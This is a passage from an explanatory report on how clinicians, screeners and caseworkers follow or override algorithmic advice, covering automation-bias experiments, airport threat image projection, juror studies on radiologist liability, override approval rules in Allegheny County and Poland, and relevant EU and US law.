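2. Reviewers receive each file as it stood at the time, without the recommendation, the decision or anything that happened later. They decide the case themselves and grade the evidence for each option.
3. The software compares their answer with the tool's and the clinician's. Reviewers cannot be harsher on overrides because they do not know which cases were overrides.
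4. An analyst adds the outcome, if there is one, in a separate column.
5. The report gives compliance errors as a share of all wrong advice and rejection errors as a share of all right advice, with separate figures for each kind of recommendation.

The separate column matters because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. A doctor who follows advice to send home a patient with a 2 percent risk of a blood clot, and later hears only that the patient had a clot, may start scanning everyone with that risk. The outcome column is also a check on the reviewers, who may make the same mistake as the tool.

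Now take a team of 20 clinicians who each decide 200 cases a year with a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. A 20 percent sample contains 800 cases (invented figures, own arithmetic):

| | Followed | Overrode | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 752 | 8 | 760 | 1% overridden |
| Advice was wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 | 70% followed |

This team's overrides prevented 12 errors and caused 8, and its more serious weakness was following 70 percent of the wrong advice. Yet staff would probably conclude that they should override less if a manager told them, accurately, that 40 percent of their overrides were mistakes, compared with fewer than 4 percent of the cases in which they followed the tool. Most followed cases turn out well because the tool is usually right, whatever the clinician contributes.

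Published results can give the same misleading impression when they report overrides as a share of all trials. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that draws on more than one kind of data. Participants overrode about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice (own arithmetic, assuming that the four groups were about the same size). The paper reports that they overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, which makes it look as if they rejected correct advice twice as readily. But the AI must have been right in about three-quarters of the trials, so participants had many more chances to override correct advice.

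### What people learn from seeing a tool fail

The most direct evidence that experiencing errors can reduce overreliance comes from training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analyzed the results of 23. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail. In training, half the students then saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it catch all ten.

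In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and later gave one false diagnosis:

| Share of students who made the error | Warned only | Also saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Acted on the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Failing to act when an aid wrongly gives no alarm is also a compliance error. Training greatly reduced this error the first time it could occur, but students who had only been warned did equally well after experiencing one real miss. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, likewise found that an aid's failures affected people more than its successes.

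However, seeing missed alarms did not make students any less likely to accept the false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, participants instead trained with an aid that gave false diagnoses. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function fails, so training has to include every kind of mistake that matters. A hospital whose tool sometimes misses tumors and sometimes flags harmless shadows would need to include examples of both in its training.

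Checking more does not guarantee a better decision either. Of the students who acted on the false diagnosis, 20 percent had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the false diagnosis. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the fall from 80 to 18 percent, unless "prevent" means eliminate. The results fit the narrower claim that exposure reduces the particular error people have seen.

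People can also overreact to seeing the results of wrong advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants forecast either how well MBA students had done or how many airline passengers each American state had. A statistical model beat the participants at both tasks. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus, some participants saw how the model had performed, some saw how a person had performed, and others saw both or neither.

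Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts (610 of 741) saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that made this comparison, the difference remained statistically significant after excluding participants who had seen the person win. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed, although their errors were larger than the model's.

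A hospital that sends its doctors a monthly list of cases in which they followed bad advice also shows them the tool's failures. Adding the doctors' own failures may not balance the list, because participants who saw both kinds of failure still turned away from the model. But two features of these experiments make the result less worrying for a clinic. Participants had to choose the model or the person for all the forecasts that counted, so they couldn't follow the model's good forecasts and override its bad ones. The model also looked wrong much more often than a tool that is right in 95 percent of cases would. In the first experiment, a forecast earned a dollar only if it came within five percentiles of the truth, and the model earned an average of $1.78 from ten forecasts, so it came that close about 18 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

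*Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) cites two findings to the contrary. Filiz and colleagues found that people gradually became less averse to an algorithm when they received regular feedback on its success rate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion fell considerably when people could change the algorithm's result, even slightly. Professionals who can override their tool can already do this.

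Recent work with language models suggests that people can quickly learn how accurate an adviser is. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after every piece of advice, and within a few rounds they had adjusted their reliance on the model to its accuracy. But the paper warns that such prompt, clear feedback may be uncommon, and rarest where overreliance does the most harm. It also reports no "truth advantage" in that experiment, and suggests that people may not pick up subtle clues that a piece of advice is true. If so, participants learned how often to trust the model without learning which pieces of advice to trust.

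The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* behaved similarly. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 percent of trials when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 66.9 percent when they also saw its advice for each kind of data and its explanations. Almost all of the detectable change was in how they treated right advice. Their treatment of wrong advice did not change significantly, and the paper concludes that the added information did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

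An overall accuracy figure alone may therefore make people follow or override advice more often in all kinds of cases. By the break-even rule, such a general increase in overriding does harm when the tool is usually right. Feedback is more likely to help if it describes where the tool goes wrong, for example by telling doctors that a third of last year's wrong recommendations relied on an outdated blood test. This would fit the finding that people learn about the specific function that failed, but none of these experiments compared such feedback with an overall accuracy figure.

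### Planting cases with known answers

A good tool rarely gives wrong advice, and staff may never learn the outcomes of the cases that would teach them the most. Airport screeners have a similar problem. They hardly ever see a real bomb in an X-ray of a bag, so they get little practice and almost no feedback, and people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. According to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, the principle is older than airport screening, and Broadbent discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

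*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the separate messages the system gives screeners when they spot the planted item, when they miss it, and when they raise an alarm although the software has planted nothing.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in the share of planted images a screener found, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 percent higher. Planted cases can therefore predict how people handle real ones. But screeners found a larger share of the planted items than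 of the smuggled ones, so finding 90 percent of planted images does not mean catching 90 percent of real threats.

For AI-assisted decisions, the closest counterpart to the airport method is the reliance drill, a proposal to insert faulty advice deliberately and see whether people notice. The airport system recorded how many threats screeners caught but provided no usable count of false alarms. If a hospital adopted this method and planted only wrong advice, a doctor who overrode everything would get a perfect score. The hospital would also have to plant correct advice, or combine the scores with reviews of real cases in which the advice was correct.

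Planting cases involves some deception, but staff can know about the program. Screeners know that the software tests them, but not when. A hospital could likewise tell its doctors that they will be tested, and what managers will do with the results. Patients have a stronger claim not to be part of a test, since faulty advice in a real record could delay treatment or lead to a harmful order.

Airport screening software tells the screener about a planted item immediately, and she then has to inspect the bag again without it. A medical order is harder to reverse, so a safer method is to add completed cases, under new names, to a radiologist's reading list and block any resulting orders. This works only for doctors who never meet the patient. In a clinic, the tests would have to take place in separate training sessions, where doctors would be more alert than usual.

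Fake cases can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images in which software had planted a threat item. They judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for items added to loose objects in a tray and 8 percent for items added to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws may get better at finding planted items without getting better at finding real bombs. Doctors might likewise learn to recognize a reused patient case from an odd date.

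The feedback can also create a false sense of security. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no planted item. Similarly, a doctor who usually sees "well spotted" after overriding planted advice might take silence after a real override to mean she was wrong. Sending the results at the end of the week, along with reviewed real cases, would avoid this.

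Planted errors also make the tool look less accurate than it is. If the tool is wrong in 10 of 200 real cases and the hospital adds 10 planted errors, the doctor sees 20 errors in 210 cases, and the apparent error rate rises from 5 to 9.5 percent. She may then override too much good advice. Adding 190 cases with right advice would keep the rate at 5 percent but double her work (own arithmetic). The hospital can instead plant fewer errors, reveal them afterwards and regularly tell staff the tool's real accuracy. Some distortion may be worth accepting. Airports, for example, plant threats partly to keep screeners from assuming they will never find one.

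### When one person has too few cases

A clinician who gets advice on 200 cases a year from a tool that is right 95 percent of the time will receive ten wrong recommendations. If she overrides three of them, she has caught 30 percent. But with only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent (own arithmetic, here and below), so we cannot tell whether she rarely or usually notices bad advice.

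Comparisons between colleagues are just as unreliable. If 20 clinicians each receive ten wrong recommendations and have a 30 percent chance of catching each one, about three clinicians will catch five or more by luck, and about three will catch one or none. Ranking them would lead to praise for the top three and retraining for the bottom three, although all 20 are equally good.

The airport data give an idea of how many cases a fair individual score needs. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. When the planted images were hard enough, reaching 0.7 took roughly 100 per screener. Averaged over the four years, it took 214 images to reach 0.8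 and 481 to reach 0.9. By the same formula, ten images would give a reliability of about 0.19, so about four-fifths of the differences between scores would be due to chance. The exact numbers depend on how much people differ and don't transfer directly to doctors, but a clinician who gets ten wrong recommendations a year has far too few cases to reach any of these targets.

Planted cases cannot close a gap of this size. To bring her up to 100 wrong recommendations a year, the hospital would have to plant 90, and about a third of all the advice she saw would then be wrong. Combining years or colleagues works better:

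| What the report covers | Wrong recommendations reviewed | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician, one year, every case | 10 | 3 | 7–65% |
| One clinician, five years, every case | 50 | 15 | 18–45% |
| Team of 20, one year, 20 percent sample | 40 | 12 | 17–47% |
| Team of 20, one year, every case | 200 | 60 | 24–37% |

As in a trial, differences between clinicians make the team figures somewhat less precise than these intervals suggest. Five years is also too long to wait, because the hospital will probably have replaced the tool by then.

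As a working rule, an organization should report the share of wrong advice caught by team rather than by person, unless each person receives at least 100 wrong recommendations in the reporting period. If the advice is 95 percent accurate, that takes 2,000 advised cases per person. A radiologist who reads thousands of screening images a year may qualify, but most clinicians and judges will not. The share of right advice overridden can be estimated from fewer cases. If the same clinician overrides 2 of her 190 right recommendations, the interval is about 0.1 to 3.8 percent, which is enough to show that she rarely rejects good advice.

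Pooling results across a team makes sense only when its members use the same tool on similar cases, and a team average can hide someone who never checks the tool's advice. Clinicians should therefore still receive their own reviewed cases, but without a personal score. These should include the cases where they followed wrong advice, which they would otherwise never hear about. They can learn from a case in which the tool used an outdated blood test, even if it is the only one they see that year.

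## Changing liability, records and supervision

A radiologist may learn from feedback that she is usually right when she overrides the tool, but she will still hesitate if one mistake could end in a lawsuit. Suppose her hospital has given her equal buttons for following and overriding the tool, asks for notes on a random sample of her decisions and sends her reviewed cases every month. She then overrides a correct warning, and the patient comes to harm. The patient's lawyer will find the warning in the file, the radiologist's insurer will ask why she dismissed it, and her manager may start checking all her overrides. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a better screen can remove the extra effort of overriding, but the extra loss D comes from other people and remains until they treat failed overrides differently. That could mean changing what jurors hear, which records the hospital keeps or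 how supervisors respond.

### What jurors hear about the tool

The chemotherapy vignettes did not include a doctor who had received no advice. A randomized study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in NEJM AI (2025) included that comparison. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

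The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had assisted the radiologist and either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. The table shows the results for the brain bleed and those of a 2026 follow-up that used the same case.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
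|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed, error rate disclosed | About 33% |
| 2025: AI found the bleed, radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan once and disagreed | 75% |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan before and after seeing its result and disagreed | 53% |

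Compared with the version without AI, the share siding with the patient was about 18 percentage points higher when the radiologist dismissed the AI's finding of a bleed (a rejection error) and about 6 points lower when both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed (a compliance error). Most of the asymmetry in this case therefore came from extra blame for overriding the AI, which is a reason to protect reasonable overrides rather than add blame for following its advice.

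Some of that extra blame may have been reasonable, because if the AI could find the bleed, perhaps a careful radiologist could have too. But courts see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. A patient whose radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm has no reason to sue, so jurors usually see cases in which the tool was right.

Telling jurors how often the tool errs could correct this impression. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. The share siding with the patient then fell from half to a third, so disclosure helped the radiologist who had followed bad advice. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who know the error rate are also more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI. Disclosure can therefore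 help the defense in both situations, but it narrows the gap between them only if it lowers the share siding with the patient by more in the second situation, where it was nearly 75 percent, than the roughly 17 points in the first.

Jurors' judgments also depend heavily on which error rate they hear. In an invented example, a tool reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 healthy scans, so it is 90 percent accurate overall. Yet 95 of its 140 warnings, or 68 percent, are false alarms, while only 5 of its 860 "normal" results are wrong. Jurors who hear only "90 percent accurate" will probably think it reckless to dismiss a warning. A fairer rule would give them the error rate for the kind of advice the radiologist received.

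### Reading the scan before seeing the advice

The follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked rather than what the jurors knew about the tool. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. Reading the scan without the AI first lowered the share of participants siding with the patient from 75 to 53 percent, close to the 56 percent in the earlier study's version without AI.

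In the version where the radiologist read first, she also looked twice, so participants may have given her credit for extra care rather than for an independent opinion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the effect of a double read is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality. It could even hurt the radiologist, because if she notices a bleed and then changes her mind because the AI marks the scan as normal, a jury will learn that she was right the first time.

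An override can be wrong even when the person who made it is protected from juries. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the advice revised very few answers, and lowering the legal risk of sticking to a first answer might lead people like them to reject even more good advice. Radiology practices should consider the errors this causes, along with the trade-off Bernstein describes between reading time and liability.

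Expected verdicts affect settlements and may affect how radiologists read scans, even when a case never reaches a jury. Grayson Baird, a coauthor of both juror studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you." Patients then undergo extra tests, which cause anxiety and discomfort. Neither study included a case against a radiologist for ordering a needless test. Such a case is less likely to end in court, so liability probably pushes radiologists toward accepting the AI's warnings much more than toward accepting its "normal" results.

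### Keeping or deleting the tool's advice

Deleting the AI's output could in principle close the gap between overriding and following. If jurors never learned about the AI, they would presumably judge both kinds of mistake as they did in the version without it. In the brain-bleed case, the 75 percent for overriding and the 50 percent for following would both become 56 percent. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions instead keep permanent records of the AI's findings on the images.

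Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether radiologists decide differently when they expect the AI results to be deleted. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from different AI programs but that the researchers had chosen. Twelve of the 90 results were wrong, with eight healthy patients' X-rays labeled "abnormal" and four cancer patients' X-rays labeled "normal."

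The experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file for one session but would be kept for the other two. In one of those two, a box also marked the area the AI flagged as suspicious. The analysis excluded one radiologist, who doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether the results would be kept.

| Radiologists' errors in the cases where the AI was wrong | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with box |
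|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up (AI said "abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Missed cancer (AI said "normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |

When radiologists expected deletion, they ordered fewer needless follow-ups (p = 0.03). They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With only five radiologists, the first difference amounts to about two decisions out of 40 and the second to about one out of 20 (own arithmetic). The participants knew that nobody could sue them, so the effect might be larger in a real hospital. The paper's main text compares keeping and deleting only for wrong advice, so it is unclear whether radiologists also rejected more correct advice when they expected deletion.

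Even if the effect is real, it removed little of the harm done by wrong advice. Radiologists who expected deletion still missed about ten times as many of these cancers as they had without AI. The box reduced missed cancers by about twice as much as deletion did, and it left the records intact. However, the session with the box always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

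Deletion would also make many of the other remedies impossible. A hospital that does not know what its tool advised cannot count compliance errors, tell staff about them or notice that the tool has started to fail. A patient harmed by a faulty tool would lose evidence against its developer. Deletion may become illegal in the EU too, because the AI Act will require organizations using high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

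As a compromise, a hospital could store the advice in a quality log that auditors can search, separate from the patient's file. This would make an override less conspicuous while preserving the evidence. But a court might order the hospital to hand over the log, and radiologists who expect this may behave as if the advice were in the file. The retention experiment did not test this arrangement. The small effect it found is a weak reason to give up an audit trail, so a hospital would do better to keep the advice and change how reviewers use it.

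### When a supervisor has to approve an override

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records about the people involved. In its early years, the software labeled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override this label, but not to follow it.

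Staff overrode the label, despite its name, for 34 to 39 percent of the reports that received it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff sent 66 percent of the labeled reports for investigation between August 2016 and December 2017. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives 61 percent for December 2016 to November 2018 and describes investigation as the default rather than an obligation.

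The software had miscalculated some scores, so some reports carried the label by mistake, which made it possible to check whether staff were overriding the right ones. Staff overrode the label on 43 percent of these reports, compared with 34 percent of all labeled reports. A mistaken label means only that the score was miscalculated, so the child could still have been at risk.

Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. These corrections did not require a supervisor's approval, but the approval rule may not explain why workers were worse at correcting mistaken labels. Workers also showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high but did not trigger the label, and those corrections required no approval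 either.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still look up the original records and had made these decisions before the tool existed. They also had reasons to disagree with it. The county's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) describes a staff survey in which only half of the call screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Those who doubted it worried that it ignored a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

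It is still unclear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate overall. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), one analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percent more accurate than workers with the tool, and another found it 2 percent less accurate. The researchers could not tell which was better. But both analyses found that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities.

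According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software now preselects an investigation for high-risk reports and no investigation for reports that score 12 or less if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

Poland's job centers had a very different experience. From 2014, software used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how clerks could change the group, but the software recorded the change and they were supposed to type in a justification. Clerks overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was a lack of time to examine each case, but clerks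 also worried that their supervisors would hold an override against them if anyone challenged it later.

Enthusiasm for the software does not explain this, since 44 percent of job centers said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. After criticism from several public bodies and a ruling by the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

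The table adds the American federal probation officers whose overrides made risk levels less accurate.

| Workplace | What an override required | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline, "mandatory screen-in" reports | Supervisor's approval | 34–39% |
| US federal probation, discretionary overrides | Full written justification and supervisor's approval | 5% |
| Polish job centers | Typed justification and a record of the change | Under 1% |

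Formal rules do not determine the override rate. Polish clerks seem to have faced lighter requirements than Allegheny's hotline workers, yet they overrode far less often. Allegheny did not expect its workers to follow the score in every case, whereas Poland's labor ministry wanted more uniform decisions. The jobs differ too much for a comparison of three workplaces to show what caused the difference.

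Override records may also miss some disagreement. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet an unemployed person's expectations. Staff also entered the interview answers, such as the main obstacle to finding work, which they chose from 22 options. A clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different answer without an override appearing in the statistics.

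### Auditing and protecting both kinds of decision

None of these workplaces tested supervision that treats following and overriding alike, so the arrangements below are proposals. The simplest is to audit both at the same rate. Suppose Allegheny's staff handle 1,000 labeled reports and override the label on 340. Under the approval rule, supervisors examine all 340 overrides and none of the 660 reports where staff followed the label. If they instead audited a random 20 percent of each group, they would examine 68 overrides and 132 followed cases (own arithmetic, here and below).

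A later audit cannot help a child whom the county wrongly decided not to visit. Where a mistake may be irreversible, supervisors can keep reviewing cases in advance but select them regardless of whether the worker disagrees with the algorithm. Reviewing all 1,000 labeled reports would nearly triple their work. Reviewing a random third, chosen before the worker decides, would take about as much time as the approval rule does now. But two-thirds of the overrides would go unreviewed, so the county would have to decide whether the approval rule catches enough dangerous overrides to justify discouraging good ones.

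Equal audit rates achieve little if supervisors closely question people who overrode the advice but barely question those who followed it. An employer could therefore promise not to discipline anyone for a bad outcome, whether they followed or overrode the advice, if they recorded the relevant evidence at the time and reviewers find the decision reasonable. This promise also avoids the distortion that equal penalties can cause.

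Protection from blame has to depend on the evidence for a decision, not on whether the decision followed the tool's advice. If an employer protected everyone who followed an approved tool, only staff who overrode it would be exposed, and the asymmetry would grow. An employer cannot bind a court. It could agree to pay staff's legal costs, and an insurer could agree not to raise premiums because of an override, but only a change in the law could create a defense for documented decisions to follow or override the tool. Staff who no longer fear blame might check less carefully or reject more good advice, so an organization should introduce such a promise as a trial and count how often staff follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

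### What current law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

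Article 14 therefore covers both following and overriding, but it does not require them to take equal effort or carry equal consequences. It does not ban demanding reasons only for overrides or auditing only overrides. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since the warning in the recruiting experiment increased checking but did not significantly improve choices.

Data-protection law deals mainly with people following algorithmic advice rather than overriding it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from the European data-protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still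 counts as solely automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement."

An override rate below 1 percent, like Poland's, could mean that no one is really reviewing the decisions or that the tool is very accurate. Setting a quota for overrides would encourage rejection errors. Sampling reviewers' reasons for both following and overriding advice, or planting cases with known answers, would give better evidence of real review.

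American law applies a related test to clinical software, exempting some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so do not have to rely primarily on it. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, advises developers on how to meet the conditions. Programs that analyze medical images do not qualify, which rules out radiology tools like those in Bernstein's studies. Where the exemption applies, it can help a doctor judge advice before she follows or overrides it, but it does not govern how her hospital, her insurer or a jury treats her afterwards.
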